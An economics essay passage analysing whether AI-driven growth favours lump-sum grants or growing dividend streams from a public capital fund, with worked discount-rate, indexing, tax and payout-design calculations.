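An extra $1,000 matters more to people when they are poor than when they are rich. Those who expect to be much richer in ten years would rather have the money now. To put a number on this, suppose that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spending, and that people give each year 0.96 times the weight of the year before. If their spending grows at a rate *g*, the interest rate at which they would be equally happy with money now or next year is:

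*r* = (1 + *g*)/0.96 − 1

The discount rate is about 6% at 2% growth and 25% at 20% growth. At a 25% rate, a fixed $1,030 a year forever is worth only $4,120, a fifth of the $20,600 lump sum. If the payment also grows by 20% a year, it is worth $1,030/(0.25 − 0.20) = $20,600, the same as the lump sum. Fast growth is therefore a good argument against a stream only if the payments don't keep up with incomes.

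The calculation applies only to people whose own spending will grow. A 45-year-old accountant who expects AI to take over their job in five years has a reason to want more of the money later, however fast the overall economy is growing.

Korinek and Lockwood ask how quickly a society should draw on fast-growing AI wealth. In their model an AI system owns all capital and reinvests most of its output, and people live entirely on a tax on that capital. A higher tax gives people more today but leaves less capital to grow. The best yearly rate is:

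*τ* = 1 − *β*^*σ* × *G*^(*σ* − 1)

Here *β* is the weight people give to next year compared with this one, *G* is the factor by which capital would grow in a year without the tax, and *σ* measures how willing people are to let their spending vary over time. With *β* at 0.96 and *σ* at 1, the best rate is 4% whatever the growth rate. Korinek and Lockwood consider values of *σ* below 1 more realistic. If *σ* is 0.5 and capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax, the best rate rises to about 11%.

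An 11% rate pays nearly three times as much as a 4% rate in the first year. But it leaves less in the fund to grow, so after about fourteen years it pays less than the 4% rate would. The higher rate helps people who need money soon and may leave today's children with less. Even an 11% rate keeps most of the fund invested each year, so in this model fast growth favours a larger stream over a lump sum.

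### Keeping a payment in step with incomes

If average income grows 20% a year, a fixed payment halves relative to that income in under four years and loses 84% of its relative value in ten. Raising the payment in line with prices doesn't prevent this, because real incomes are growing. Iran's payment lost its value to inflation, but this decline would happen even without inflation.

Growiec and colleagues suggest linking payments to either total output or capital. The results of these two links differ more as machines take over more work. Suppose output rises by 20% a year for ten years, while capital's share of income rises from 40% to 70%. The table shows what a payment of $1,030 would become under each link, in today's prices.

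| Payment linked to | Amount after ten years | Relative to average income (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | $1,030 | 16 |
| Total wages | about $3,200 | 50 |
| Total output | about $6,400 | 100 |
| Capital income | about $11,200 | 175 |

Many public pensions are indexed to wages, which would be a bad choice here. Linking payments to output keeps them in step with the economy, while linking them to capital income also offsets part of the fall in wages.

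The tax that funds the payment also needs to be chosen carefully. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, AI software eventually becomes so abundant that its share of income shrinks towards zero, so a dividend funded by a tax on the use of AI models would shrink too. They find a firmer base in a proposal by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, under which governments would auction a limited number of permits to build robots and AI chips and share out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before building anything, which would make the charge harder to evade than a tax on later profits. The model leaves out people's preferences and the structure of markets, so it can be used to rank these options but not to estimate how much any of them would raise.

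When a fund grows quickly, averaging makes its payouts lag behind its value. At 20% annual growth, the mean of the last five yearly values is only 72% of the latest one, so a 5% rule pays out 3.6% of the fund's latest value. Alaska's version would pay about 3%. After a record year for Alaska's fund, the state's chief budget analyst expected the gain to take several years to reach the annual draw, according to the Juneau Empire's *Permanent fund earnings were record-breaking, but annual draws are average*. A fund could correct for the lag with a higher percentage, but would then pay out too much if growth stopped.

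#### Claims that people cannot sell

Equal claims on capital need no indexing, but fast growth makes it matter more whether people can sell them. Growiec and colleagues recommend banning sales to keep ownership from concentrating. If a fund earns 20% a year and pays out 5%, a claim worth $20,600 today is worth about $76,000 in ten years. Someone who sells in the first year gives up most of that, unless the price already reflects the expected growth. Competition among well-informed buyers would push the price up. Where buyers know much more than sellers, as with Russia's vouchers, many people would sell too cheaply.

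A ban on sales prevents people from leaving a badly managed fund. Growiec and colleagues mention a 1994 proposal by the economist John Roemer that deals with this problem. Every adult would receive coupons that they could exchange for shares in competing mutual funds, but never for money. People could move to a better fund, and the rich couldn't buy them out. However, someone who needs cash for a deposit or a debt would be no better off.

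### Work and training when wages fall

Much of the evidence on lump sums and streams concerns how far people cut back on work. That matters less once machines can do the same work more cheaply, because the economy loses little output and the government loses less tax revenue when someone works less. Korinek and Lockwood show that the maximum revenue from taxing wages, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

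They also discuss whether governments should then pay people only if they work. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs had earlier concluded that this makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social ties, political stability or a structure to the day. Otherwise people do best if they can choose freely.

The labour findings matter more in the years before full automation. In Growiec and colleagues' model, people move into the essential tasks that AI can't yet do, where their work is scarce and well paid. If a payment then leads nurses or electricians to work fewer hours, the loss is larger than it would be today. Nobody knows how long that period would last. The lottery estimates remain useful throughout it, although they don't cover people who want to work and can't find a job.

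Giving everyone money would not slow the loss of jobs, at least according to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). In its model, a firm that replaces workers saves *s* on each task, but the workers it lays off then spend less. The lost spending, *ℓ*, falls on all *N* firms, so each firm feels only a small part of the harm it causes. It automates a share *α* of its tasks, up to the point where:

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0

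The term *kα* is the rising cost of automating further tasks. A basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not people have lost their jobs. It raises every firm's profits but does not appear in this equation, so firms automate just as much as before. The same would be true of a universal lump sum. Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as severance pay or wage insurance, make *ℓ* smaller, which reduces the harm from each layoff without needing to prevent it.

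#### Grants for courses and businesses

The case for a capital grant depends on people having something worthwhile to invest in. Suppose the $20,000 mechanic's course that Ackerman and Alstott used as an example raises earnings by $5,000 a year. At 5% interest, it pays for itself in under five years. But if AI erodes the gain by 20% each year, the extra earnings are worth $5,000/(0.05 + 0.20) = $20,000 in total, so the mechanic gains nothing even over a whole career. If the gain shrinks any faster, the course loses money. A lump sum for training is therefore a good idea only for someone entering a trade that will last.

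Businesses might hold up better because their owners can use AI too, although so can their competitors. The Kenyan experiment by Egger and colleagues suggests that a small business may benefit as much when its customers receive cash as when its owner does. Business revenues rose by 65% in villages that received transfers and by 48% in nearby villages that didn't, with little new investment. Sales rose no more for businesses whose owners had received cash than for others. In an automated economy, a hairdresser or a music teacher might gain more from clients who receive a steady dividend than from a grant to expand.

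If neither work nor small businesses pay, the best use of a lump sum is to buy shares and live on the income. This turns the lump sum into a stream, with the recipient alone bearing the market risk.

### Mixing a grant with an income

A fund can combine lump sums with a dividend. With $7 trillion, it could sell nearly a quarter of its shares to pay everyone $5,000 at the start, then pay a dividend of about $780 a year from what was left. Or it could keep all its shares and give $20,600 to each of the roughly 4.2 million Americans who turn 18 every year. Those grants would take about a quarter of the yearly payout and leave an annual dividend of about $775.

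The grant at 18 avoids a mass sale and reaches every later generation. But it leaves out everyone who is already an adult, including the workers AI is most likely to displace in the next few years. These adults would give up about $255 a year to pay for other people's grants. A fund could instead let each adult claim a grant once, at any age, but it would again have to sell a large part of its shares if many people claimed in the same year.

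Staged release spreads out both the market risk and the temptation to spend. Suppose the fund plans to pay each person $20,600 in five yearly parts of $4,120, and share prices halve after the second. The remaining parts fall to $2,060, for a total of $14,420. That is less than a single payment just before the crash and more than one just after it. The fund would still have to sell $1.4 trillion of shares a year, and a new government could cancel any unpaid parts.

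Under partial conversion, people receive a dividend and can exchange part of it for cash up front. Someone who gave up a quarter of their claim would get $5,150 now and about $770 a year from then on. If a fifth of the population did this in one year, the fund would need $350 billion, as much as it pays in dividends. People could sell only to the fund, so private investors could not accumulate their claims. This answers most of the objection that Growiec and colleagues raise to sales. Limiting conversion to a quarter of the claim also protects people from losing their whole income through one bad decision.

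A five-year average works well for setting dividends, but the fund would have to use current prices when it converts claims to cash. If it used the average, then in the year after AI shares halved it would pay 80% more for each claim than the claim was worth, and everybody would have a reason to cash in at the expense of those who stayed. At current prices, though, people who lost their jobs in a crash would get $2,575 for the quarter that had been worth $5,150. Demand for cash would also be highest in a recession, when, as the Hoover Institution warns, governments would already be under pressure to spend the fund on other things.

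An advance on future dividends would suit many of these people better than a permanent sale. Someone could borrow $5,150 from the fund at 5% and repay it by giving up the $1,030 annual dividend for about six years. The full dividend would then resume, including any growth in the meantime. If the dividend halved, repayment would take about fourteen years. The fund would also lose money on borrowers who died or left the country before repaying.
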